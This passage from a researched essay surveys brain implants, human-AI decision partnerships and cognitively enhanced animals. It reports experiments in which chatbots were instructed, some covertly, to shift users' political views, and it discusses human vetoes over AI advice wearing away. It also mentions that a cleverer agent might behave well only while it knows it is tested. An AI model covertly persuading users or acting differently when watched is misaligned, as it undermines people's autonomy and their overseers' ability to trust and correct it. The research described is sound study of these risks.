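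Connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue might avoid the problem of translation, because neurons already adapt to signals from other neurons. Greatly improving problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections. Current implants have fewer than ten thousand, and electrodes tend to kill neurons where they go in.

### Stimulation that improves memory

The closest thing to enhancement so far is electrical stimulation during learning. Most volunteers in these studies have epilepsy, and their doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures.

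Ezzyat and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, tested 25 such patients on lists of words. They first trained software to recognise, from each patient's brain activity, when the patient was unlikely to remember a word. The software then stimulated the side of the temporal lobe at those moments. Patients recalled about 15% more words, for example eleven or twelve instead of ten.

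Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded which firing patterns in the hippocampus, a region needed for new memories, accompanied patients' correct answers on a picture-matching task. They then stimulated each patient with a pattern modelled on that patient's own activity. Performance on the task rose by about 37% from baseline, though only a handful of patients took part.

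Stimulation can also impair memory. *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) reports this result from a study of 49 patients. The researchers did not time the current to the brain's momentary state, which may partly explain why their results differed from those of the successful experiments. Those experiments mostly helped people with epilepsy at moments when their memory was working poorly, so they may have brought memory closer to normal without raising anyone above it. Remembering more words is also very different from reasoning better.

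### Changes in character after deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation gives the best evidence about how a permanent implant may affect motives, because surgeons have treated well over 100,000 people with it, mostly for Parkinson's disease. A battery in the chest sends more than a hundred pulses a second to electrodes deep in the brain. The electrodes are commonly placed in the subthalamic nucleus, which helps people hold back an action while they decide.

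People normally slow down when two options look about equally good. Frank and colleagues found in *Hold Your Horses* (2007) that patients whose brain stimulators were on did not slow down, and sometimes chose faster. Patients on dopamine drugs still slowed down, so the two treatments affect decisions in different ways.

Leentjens and colleagues described a more extreme case in 2004. A 62-year-old Dutch man became manic under stimulation, ran up debts and did not think anything was wrong. With the stimulator off, he was reasonable but could barely move. His doctors switched it off and asked him to choose between the two states, and he decided to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on. He therefore made the decision with his unaltered values, as the realistic agent in the theory of self-modification would want. This would not be possible with an implant that nobody can safely switch off.

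Such cases seem to be rare, but estimates vary widely. Temel and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of 1,398 patients and found depression in 8%, mania or a milder form of it in 4%, and personality change in less than 0.5%. Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked 27 patients and their caregivers a year after surgery, and about 22% of the patients and 44% of the caregivers reported a change in personality. Most of the gap between the studies probably comes from differences in what counts as a change and whether anyone asks about it. The difference between patients and caregivers is more troubling, because it suggests that patients are often not the first to notice a change.

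Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argue in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018) that ethicists have built a large literature on a few striking cases. Gilbert and colleagues found little first-hand research and no agreed way to measure personality. Parkinson's disease itself also changes people, and the dopamine drugs that treat it can cause compulsive gambling or sexual behaviour. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) often lets doctors reduce those drugs. Lhommée and colleagues (2012) followed 63 patients through such a reduction and found that compulsive behaviour largely disappeared but apathy became more common.

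The sceptics are probably right that stimulation seldom radically changes a patient's personality. But stimulation meant to treat movement problems has sometimes altered patients' self-restraint or mood, and a device designed to change how healthy people think would act on brain circuits more closely involved in their motives. A change too small to count as a symptom could also matter a great deal in someone with unusual power.

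### Devices that adjust themselves

Older brain stimulators deliver the same current until a doctor changes it. Newer ones measure a brain rhythm associated with stiffness and adjust the current automatically, and the FDA approved one for Parkinson's disease in 2025. Scangos and colleagues (2021) used the same approach to treat one woman's severe depression. Their device detected a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her depression and delivered six seconds of stimulation each time, up to 300 times a day. Her symptoms improved within days.

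It seems fair to treat what she did afterwards as her own, because she wanted to recover and the device removed an obstacle. The answer is less clear if a device calms someone just as they are about to object. The person would act on the feelings they had at that moment, but someone else would have decided in advance which feelings could last. Such a device could protect an enhanced person's values by correcting any drift, or it could prevent a justified change of heart. Engineers would build it the same way in both cases, so which of these it does depends largely on who chooses the target.

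### Who else can reach the implant

Recording devices mainly threaten privacy. An attacker with access to a user's imagined speech could learn what the user was planning before they told anybody. Paradromics has found that its participant's brain activity shows different patterns when she attempts speech and when she only imagines it. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded imagined sentences with up to 74% accuracy and tested a safeguard that keeps the decoder off until the user thinks of a password.

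Devices that stimulate the brain could let an attacker influence a person's plans. *Brainjacking* (Pycroft et al., 2016) distinguishes crude attacks, such as draining the battery, from targeted ones that cause pain or weaken impulse control. Targeted attacks are hard for a stranger because they require detailed knowledge of the patient and the position of the electrodes, but the manufacturer and the clinic already have much of this information. A company that updated the software of 100,000 implants could also slightly shift many people's moods at once, by mistake or on purpose, and each person might attribute the change to ordinary events in their life.

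A manufacturer can also do harm by going out of business. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes Rita Leggett, an Australian woman whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. It never stimulated her brain, but she came to regard it as part of herself. When the company ran out of money, she tried to buy the device, but surgeons removed it against her wishes.

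Two fairly simple protections are a limit on the current built into the hardware, where no update can raise it, and an off switch that works without the company's servers. Neither helps a user whose motives have changed so much that they no longer want to press the switch, as the Dutch patient's doctors found. Somebody who knew the person before the operation should therefore be able to ask for a pause.

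## People who decide together with AI systems

Anyone who asks an AI for advice and then acts on it is already part of a hybrid system, in which a person and a machine reach decisions together without surgery. This route to superintelligence is attractive because each new release of the AI can make the pair more capable, so nobody has to risk altering human motives. However, the person's understanding doesn't improve along with the AI.

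### Licklider's symbiosis

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described the idea when few people had used a computer. Its model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live or reproduce without the other. Licklider had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then saw the answer within seconds. He wanted computers to take over this clerical work. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare cases that the program could not.

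Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought machines might eventually do most thinking alone, and that the partnership between people and machines would last until then, which might be 10 years or 500. He suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for a less desirable arrangement, in which engineers try to automate a system fully, fall short, and leave human operators to do whatever the machine can't. A partnership could gradually become this kind of system without anybody choosing it.

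### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each had a computer beside him. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. His main advantage had been in calculating tactics, which the computers now did for both players.

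In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster who had computers and a strong human partner.

They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). For each move they picked about three candidates, divided the analysis between them and compared the evaluations of two chess programs whose habits they knew well. Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of practice games. At one point nearly every program recommended a quiet pawn move, but the pair moved their queen instead because this would force their opponent to misplace his own queen. Kasparov concluded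 that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The human advantage was already debatable. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later, stronger program to judge games from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose that program's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of computers playing alone.

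By 2017, teams of humans and chess programs had more or less lost their advantage over programs playing alone. A program playing alone won a freestyle tournament that year, and the best team with a human member came third. Google's AlphaZero, starting from only the rules, reached superhuman strength within 24 hours. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to such teams. People had once been useful for deciding which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that now makes that choice itself, switching among up to ten differently trained programs, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

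Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because players have far more time for each move and may use any program they like. Edwards, the 32nd world champion, won the title with only two more wins than losses, and he admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his wins came from a clerical error. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, and ten people shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of one player. No program competed alone in that final, so the players may have added something to their programs' play, but not enough to beat anyone else who had a program.

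avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful partnership of this kind will last more than ten years, since the human soon becomes a liability. A commenter replied that games with few options and no hidden information are a poor guide to other work. Chess differs in another way that matters more for safety. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so removing the human takes no values out of the decision. In a hospital or a ministry, people also have to decide what would count as a good result.

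### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination gained 0.19, but this is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

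The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
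| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The bird-watchers could tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while the people reading hotel reviews mostly could not.

Newer AI might have changed this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no clear overall loss or gain when it counted only the experiments from 2022 and 2023. But the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, and found a similar pattern in almost entirely different studies. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the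 AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents did most of the reviewing and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the figures may be wrong. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although those studies may have differed in other ways too.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) gives the best evidence that people and AI together can do better than either alone. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. Talking with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, which put the pair above the model alone. People improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not answer alone. Those who were better at working out what information the AI had gained more from it,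 though they were no better at solving problems by themselves.

Conversation with the AI seems to have been important. In a second dataset, people received the AI's advice with an explanation but could not ask it anything. They did worse than people without AI on every question that the AI got wrong.

These results are encouraging for people who want to keep humans involved, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was wrong on 29% of the questions. A person has fewer chances to correct a model that is wrong on 2%, and its remaining errors are probably harder to recognise.

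### When overruling the adviser makes things worse

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review. Giving that decision to someone with ordinary decent values can make a hybrid system safer than an AI alone, but only if the person understands the AI's advice well enough to tell a harmful plan from a good one.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and a person has a lower accuracy h. The person distrusts the AI but cannot tell when it is wrong, so in a share q of cases, chosen at random, they ignore it and decide alone. The pair's accuracy is

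(1 − q)a + qh = a − q(a − h)

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and the person decides alone in 20% of cases, the pair is right 92% of the time. The pair makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, whereas the AI alone would make 50. By this formula, the people judging hotel reviews did about as well as they would have if they had ignored the AI at random in 22% of cases.

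A person can do better by overruling selectively. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the pair's accuracy that takes account of how often the person accepts right and wrong advice. If the person and the AI make their errors independently, it follows that overruling helps only when

(chance of insisting when right) ÷ (chance of insisting when wrong) > [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)]

where insisting means keeping one's own answer when the AI disagrees. The table shows what this requires of someone who is right 80% of the time.

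| AI's accuracy | Pair's accuracy if the person decides alone in a random 20% of cases | How many times likelier the person must be to insist when right than when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 88% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 92% | 4.8 |
| 99% | 95.2% | 25 |

As the AI improves, a person whose skill stays the same has to get much better at judging their own mistakes just to avoid doing harm.

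Firms that give up the veto then have a competitive advantage. Suppose two firms use the same AI, but only one keeps a human with a veto, as in the example. That firm makes 60% more mistakes than its rival and pays an extra salary, so its customers have good reason to switch. Once most firms have dropped the veto, society may find it hard to manage without the AI systems.

The veto might still have been worth keeping. Suppose that one AI recommendation in 10,000 would cause a disaster because the AI is pursuing something its users don't want, and that a person deciding alone would always avoid it. Over 10,000 decisions, the random veto adds 300 ordinary mistakes and prevents 0.2 disasters on average, so it is worthwhile if one disaster is worse than 1,500 ordinary mistakes. But a firm that makes 1,000 decisions a year has about a 90% chance of having no disaster in a given year. Its managers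 would see the extra mistakes but probably not the disasters the veto prevents, and the victims of a disaster might not be their customers.

People may also stop using a veto they officially still have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience only partly protected them. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

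One remedy is to have the person answer before seeing the AI's answer, and to call in a tiebreaker when the two disagree. *Beyond AI advice* compares this arrangement with ordinary advice. In the example above, with a second person who is also right 80% of the time as tiebreaker, accuracy would be 94.4%. That is only 0.6 percentage points below the AI alone, and a person would have formed an independent view of every case. But the second person would have to look at 23% of the cases, so the arrangement would cost more than using the AI alone. It also fails if neither person can understand the question.

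### Whether AI changes its users' minds

The AI may also change the person's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations about British policies and charitable giving. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policies, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

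The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading makes lasting value drift from one conversation less likely, but it does little to protect a veto, because people often accept or reject advice within minutes of reading it, before any effect can fade.

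The AI systems in this experiment were instructed to persuade people, so the results do not show that AI assistants try to persuade the people they work with without being told to. The experiment also measured opinions about policies rather than underlying values. Someone can change their mind about a policy because they have learned something about its effects, while still wanting the same things for other people. But good values offer little protection against false information. A person who cares about the poor but believes a false claim about what would help them may support a policy that makes them poorer.

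Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. Support for a specific proposal shifted by about 1 percentage point, which on its own could be due to chance. Other participants used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

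The hidden campaign had a weak effect partly because its subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. Those who did encounter the arguments still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation. Users in the hidden campaign also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

These findings are more reassuring about a company that wants to shift its customers' views on one political question unnoticed than about people who work with an AI all day, because those people constantly discuss the subject of their decisions with it. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which in one group was instructed to present social media favourably. Views in that group shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and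 0.10 remained three weeks later. The main experiment's eight weeks are also short compared with a career, and its hidden instructions were deliberately mild. Still, participants whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot the most openings to influence them were no more affected than the rest, which is some evidence against the effect building up steadily.

An AI supplier might therefore have the most influence over its heaviest users, including officials and managers who make decisions for other people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly put the same questions to a chatbot and look for changes in its answers, since hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what it writes. This should work fairly well for political slant, but much less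 well for advice on a technical plan that neither the auditors nor the user can follow.

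## Animals with altered or partly human brains

Unlike enhanced people, emulations and human-AI pairs, which all begin with at least some human motives, an animal made much more intelligent would begin with the motives of its own species, and nobody could ask it what they were. No laboratory is trying to produce a superintelligent animal, but since 1999 biologists have made mice and monkeys that learn slightly better than others of their species, mostly to study disease or the evolution of the human brain. Some writers think people should raise animals' intelligence much more.

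### Mice that learn faster

In 1999 Joe Tsien's laboratory at Princeton University gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor. When two connected neurons are active together, this receptor helps to strengthen their connection, and most neuroscientists regard this strengthening as a basis of learning. The altered mice made more NR2B in the forebrain, and their connections strengthened more easily. According to a press report republished by IATP, they excelled at tasks including recognising a Lego piece they had encountered before, finding a platform hidden under water and remembering cues that warned of a mild shock.

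The change that made the mice cleverer probably also made them suffer more. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) report in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* that mice with extra NR2B reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to inflammation. The extra receptors were also active in two brain areas involved in pain.

*Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning* describes a 2013 experiment in which newborn mice received human glial progenitors, which grow into the brain's non-neuronal support cells. The human cells spread widely and passed chemical signals along three times as fast as the mouse cells did. The mice learned mazes, object locations and warning signals better than ordinary mice, while mice that received mouse glia did not improve. The neuroscientist Robert Malenka, who was not involved,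 called the work "very exciting and surprising" in Cossins's *Mice Learn Faster with Human Glia*.

### Human DNA in monkeys and mice

In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (2019), Shi, Luo and colleagues used a virus to put the human version of MCPH1, a gene involved in brain growth, into rhesus monkey embryos. Two of the eight first-generation monkeys died before birth, and one died at 76 days. The team bred three more fetuses from a survivor and killed them to examine their brains.

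The altered monkeys' brains were no larger than normal, but they matured more slowly, as human brains do. Grey matter volume in the cortex peaked 164 days late on average. The altered monkeys did better and responded faster than ordinary ones in a memory test, which required them to pick out a coloured shape they had seen up to 32 seconds earlier. Shi and colleagues call these results preliminary. Only five altered monkeys survived infancy, so one or two gifted animals could account for much of the difference. The team also compared nine everyday behaviours, such as feeding, sleep and self-injury, and found no change, but none of these was a measure of how kindly or cruelly the monkeys treated each other.

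In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave macaques SRGAP2C, a gene that only humans have. The monkeys' brains developed late and were still growing at three years. The monkeys also became better at planning and carrying out movements.

Another gene found only in humans, ARHGAP11B, arose about five million years ago. Heide and Huttner (2020), in *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models*, describe how their team put it into marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are normally smooth. The team included the gene's human control sequence, so the gene was about as active as in a human fetus. By day 101 of pregnancy, the altered fetuses had a larger neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thought, and it had begun to fold. The team let none of them be born, because nobody could predict how they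 would behave or whether they would suffer, for example from seizures. Mice with the same gene kept a larger neocortex into adulthood and showed better cognitive abilities, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*. *Unraveling Neurodevelopment*, a 2025 review, describes a similar result in mice with the human gene SERPINA3. Their brains developed folds and their memory improved.

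Recent work has focused on human accelerated regions, short stretches of DNA that barely changed during most of animal evolution and then changed quickly in humans. About 3,000 are known, and most lie outside genes and probably help control when genes are active. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reported that mice with the human version of one such region, HARE5, grew brains about 6.5% larger. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) studied another region, partly by removing it. Mice without it adapted less well when a task changed. This shows that the region matters, but not that the human version would make a mouse smarter. *So Fragile, So Human*, a 2026 review, describes one human variant that makes neurons in a dish grow longer fibres.

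### Human brain tissue in rats and mice

A third method starts with organoids, pea-sized clusters of brain tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells. In 2022 Revah and colleagues transplanted them into the brains of newborn rats. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* reports that the human neurons connected with the rats' own and responded to what the rats sensed. Activating the human neurons with light could also prompt trained rats to seek a reward. The rats gained no obvious ability, and a later review, *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, notes that they did no better or worse than other rats at exploring, recognising new objects or learning to fear a signal. In a different experiment, Dong and colleagues found that mice with human tissue in the prefrontal cortex showed a stronger learned fear. A graft can therefore alter an animal's emotions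 without making it noticeably more intelligent.

In the rats, the human tissue reached about a third of one side of the cortex before the faster-growing rat neurons limited it. In September 2026 the same Stanford laboratory, led by Sergiu Pașca, removed this competition by breeding mice without most of their cortex and filling much of the gap with human cells, according to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026). Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) reports that the grafts sent working connections to the rest of the brain and the spinal cord.

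*These mice have human (nerve cells) on the brain* (Dolgin, 2026) reports no sign that the mice are unusually intelligent, although human tissue dominates their cortex. This may be partly because the human tissue had little part in most of what the grafted mice did. *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (Move the Needle, 2026) describes mice with no graft and hardly any cortex that still walked about and explored, with problems only in fine coordination and memory. The human tissue also had no time to mature, since a mouse lives two or three years and the human cortex takes about two decades to develop.

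### The distance from human-level thought

These animals only do better at tasks that their unaltered relatives can also do. Some more reliably remember a shape for half a minute, and others find a platform sooner. None has learned a language, and none could help design a better version of itself, which an intelligence explosion would require.

A person has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. If the HARE5 change increased a mouse's neuron count by 6.5% and researchers could repeat that gain indefinitely, they would need about 113 gains in a row to reach the human number. Matching that number would not be enough to produce human intelligence: an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum.

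Starting from an ape would help, but sequencing has found more than three million DNA differences between humans and other hominids, and it doesn't reveal which ones matter (Wu, 2019, *After many a summer dies the swan*). If only one in a thousand affects thought, that still leaves 3,000 changes to make. Researchers have tried a few of them, nearly always one at a time.

### Proposals to raise animals to human intelligence

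Science-fiction writers use "uplift" to mean deliberately raising animals' intelligence to a human-like level. Dvorsky (2006) argues that people have a duty to attempt it. He expects humans to enhance themselves, and thinks it would be hypocritical to keep the benefits from other species that can think and feel. He says uplifted animals could run their own lives and take part in politics. He appeals to Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's "capabilities" approach, which measures well-being by what individuals are able to do and be.

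In *Should We Enhance Animals?* (2009), the bioethicist Sarah Chan argues that if enhancing humans is a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be one too. Someone who thinks human enhancement is permissible but not obligatory can accept this without accepting a duty to enhance animals.

The capabilities approach may not support Dvorsky either. Nussbaum judges an animal's life by what is normal for a flourishing member of its own species, and a chimpanzee can flourish without being able to vote. Much of what Dvorsky wants for animals, such as freedom from captivity, requires people to change their behaviour but doesn't require altering the animals. The first uplifted chimpanzee might also be very lonely, since other chimpanzees would bore it and people might not accept it.

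Robert Streiffer raised a different problem in *At the Edge of Humanity* (2005). If an experiment gives an animal a higher moral status, the laboratory is unlikely to treat it as that status demands. He does not think gaining the status is necessarily bad for the animal. As long as nobody knows which transplants would raise an animal's status, he would either end the experiments at the embryo stage or restrict which human cells researchers may add. Heide and Huttner used much the same reasoning when they decided to stop before birth.

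### What makes an enhanced animal hard to trust

An animal's motives suit a particular way of life. Chimpanzees live in groups that defend territory, and Wilson and colleagues (2014) counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees in 18 communities. They found only one suspected killing among bonobos, though researchers have watched bonobos for far less time. Both species are equally closely related to humans, so the choice of species might matter more to safety than anything researchers did afterwards. But Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos were aggressive towards one another more often than male chimpanzees were.

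A human upbringing does not reliably replace these motives. Several American families raised chimpanzees almost as children and gave them up when they became too strong to control. In 2009 a chimpanzee named Travis, who had lived with a Connecticut couple since infancy, severely injured his owner's friend. An ape with language might absorb more human morality than Travis could, but its keepers would be relying on that before they had any evidence for it.

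They also couldn't question it until the enhancement had largely succeeded. Tajima and colleagues found in 2025 that mice with the human form of a protein called NOVA1 made different calls, but these calls were not a language. Behaviour can reveal something about an animal's concern for others. Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) showed that a rat will learn to open a door to free a trapped companion, and will often leave it some chocolate. In a later experiment, rats that had grown up among another strain helped strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. This suggests that an enhanced animal's early company could affect whom it cared about. However, a much cleverer animal might behave well because it knew it was being tested, as an emulation might if it suspected a test.

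Consent is a bigger obstacle with altered animals than with children. Parents who choose an embryo can expect the child to share many of their values and perhaps to approve of the choice. People who altered an ape would have little basis for guessing what it would later approve of.

An animal's moral status can also make an experiment harder to keep safe. Researchers can normally end an animal experiment by killing the animal, as Shi and colleagues did with the three monkey fetuses. If the animal came to think like a person, killing it would become much harder to justify at about the stage when it first became able to do serious harm. A committee's approval for work on an ordinary monkey would no longer fit the experiment. To run such a programme safely, researchers would therefore have to decide beforehand where the animal would live, who would represent its interests and how to restrain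 it humanely if it turned out to be dangerous.

### Breeding foxes for friendliness

The longest attempt to change an animal's attitude to others began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. When each pup was one month old, experimenters offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. They repeated this test every month and gave each fox a final grade at seven or eight months. Foxes that fled or bit got the lowest grade, those that tolerated handling got the next, and those that wagged their tails and whined for attention got the one above that. In the sixth generation, the experimenters had to add an "elite" grade for pups that sought people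 out, sniffing and licking them as dogs do.

Usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females went on to breed. The foxes had little other contact with people, so that training would not explain the result. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations. Their blood contained much less stress hormone than that of other farm foxes. Hare and colleagues (2005) found that tame fox pups also followed human pointing and glances about as well as puppies did, a skill nobody had selected for.

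The experiment became famous for physical changes that seemed to come with tameness. Trut gave these frequencies:

| Trait | Tame foxes, per 100,000 | Other farm foxes, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White star on the head | 12,400 | 710 |
| Curled tail | 9,400 | 830 |
| Floppy ears | 230 | 170 |
| Shortened tail | 140 | 2 |

Many biologists took this as evidence that friendliness belongs to a package of traits that domestication produces together. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord and colleagues traced the founding foxes to farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Photographs taken there in the 1920s, decades before Belyaev began, show tame foxes with white patches. Such traits could have become common in his small population through chance and inbreeding. Trut and colleagues replied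 that the Canadian foxes had behaved nothing like the elite ones. The criticism is strong against the claim that physical changes accompany tameness, and the table shows that floppy ears stayed very rare. It weakens the finding about behaviour much less, though starting with foxes that were already partly tame may have made the change look faster than it would be in wild animals.

So selection can make a mammal much friendlier within a few decades if its generations last a year. In people, 30 generations would take about 750 years. Iterated embryo selection would be faster, but it could not use the fox method, which tests how a living pup reacts to an offered hand. Using the fox method on people would also mean deciding who may have children by a personality test, which hardly anyone would accept.

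Even if the fox test were acceptable, it measures the wrong thing for a theory of benevolence. It selects for low fear of people and eagerness for their company. The handlers feed the foxes and control the cages, so a fox loses nothing by being friendly to them. Nobody selected the foxes for how they treat weaker animals, and tame foxes presumably enjoy eating mice as much as wild ones do. Their better reading of human gestures isn't evidence of kindness either. Pearce warns in his slides, *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, that a partial skill at reading minds also makes for better interrogators and torturers. People who selected enhanced minds by how pleasant they were to their examiners would risk the same result, minds that are charming to the examiners but not necessarily kind to others.

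A more useful experiment would selectively breed rats that free trapped, unfamiliar rats that can never help them in return, then check whether their descendants also help other species. This would test whether selection can widen concern for others, but not whether that concern would survive a large increase in intelligence.

### Rules on chimeras

Chimeras, such as Pașca's mice, are animals with cells from two species. Most rules on them concern primates, human cells in animal embryos, and human eggs or sperm in animals.

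Many laboratories follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which the society revised in 2021. The revised guidelines prohibit putting an embryo of mixed human and animal cells into the womb of a woman or a great ape, and breeding chimeras that might produce human eggs or sperm. Other transfers into animals need specialist review. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health suspended funding in 2015 for work that adds human stem cells to very early animal embryos. The suspension does not cover transplants into newborn rats. Japan, by contrast, began in 2019 to allow researchers, case by case, to bring chimeric animals to birth.

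British guidance follows a 2011 report by the Academy of Medical Sciences, which recommended against putting enough human neurons into a monkey to risk human-like behaviour. A 2009 Louisiana law makes it a crime to create an animal whose brain derives "wholly or predominantly" from human neural tissue, though it exempts research animals that merely carry human genes. It is unclear whether the law would cover Pașca's mice, because their cortex is mostly human but the parts beneath it are not.

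These rules have two gaps. Several of them would not apply to a monkey made more intelligent by changes to its genes, without any human cells. They also barely address the animal's motives. A reviewer would normally ask about pain, human-like abilities and reproduction, but would have no particular reason to ask whether the altered animal had become more dangerous to others.

### Whether the theory should cover animals

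There are strong practical reasons to leave animals out of the theory. Nobody is pursuing this route to superintelligence, and the closest thing to a plan is Vinge's suggestion, in an essay, of putting electrodes in animal embryos. Rhesus monkeys take four or five years to produce a new generation, and each experiment is very expensive and yields a very small gain. A theory that only has to guide people who are about to build something can ignore enhanced animals for decades.

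Enhanced animals are included here because they help separate parts of the theory that are easy to confuse. Omohundro's argument that an agent protects its goals would apply to any ape that could foresee the effects of changing itself, whatever it wanted. The argument that enhanced people are "pre-aligned" depends on their starting with ordinary human motives, so it would not cover the ape. Hänni's version, in which similar beings raised in similar ways end up with similar values, implies that an enhanced bonobo would be safer than an enhanced octopus, and both perhaps safer than an unfamiliar machine. Millidge, who thinks the best human morals come from culture and language, should expect an ape's species to matter less once it could read. Enhancing an animal would test that disagreement, but it would be very reckless.

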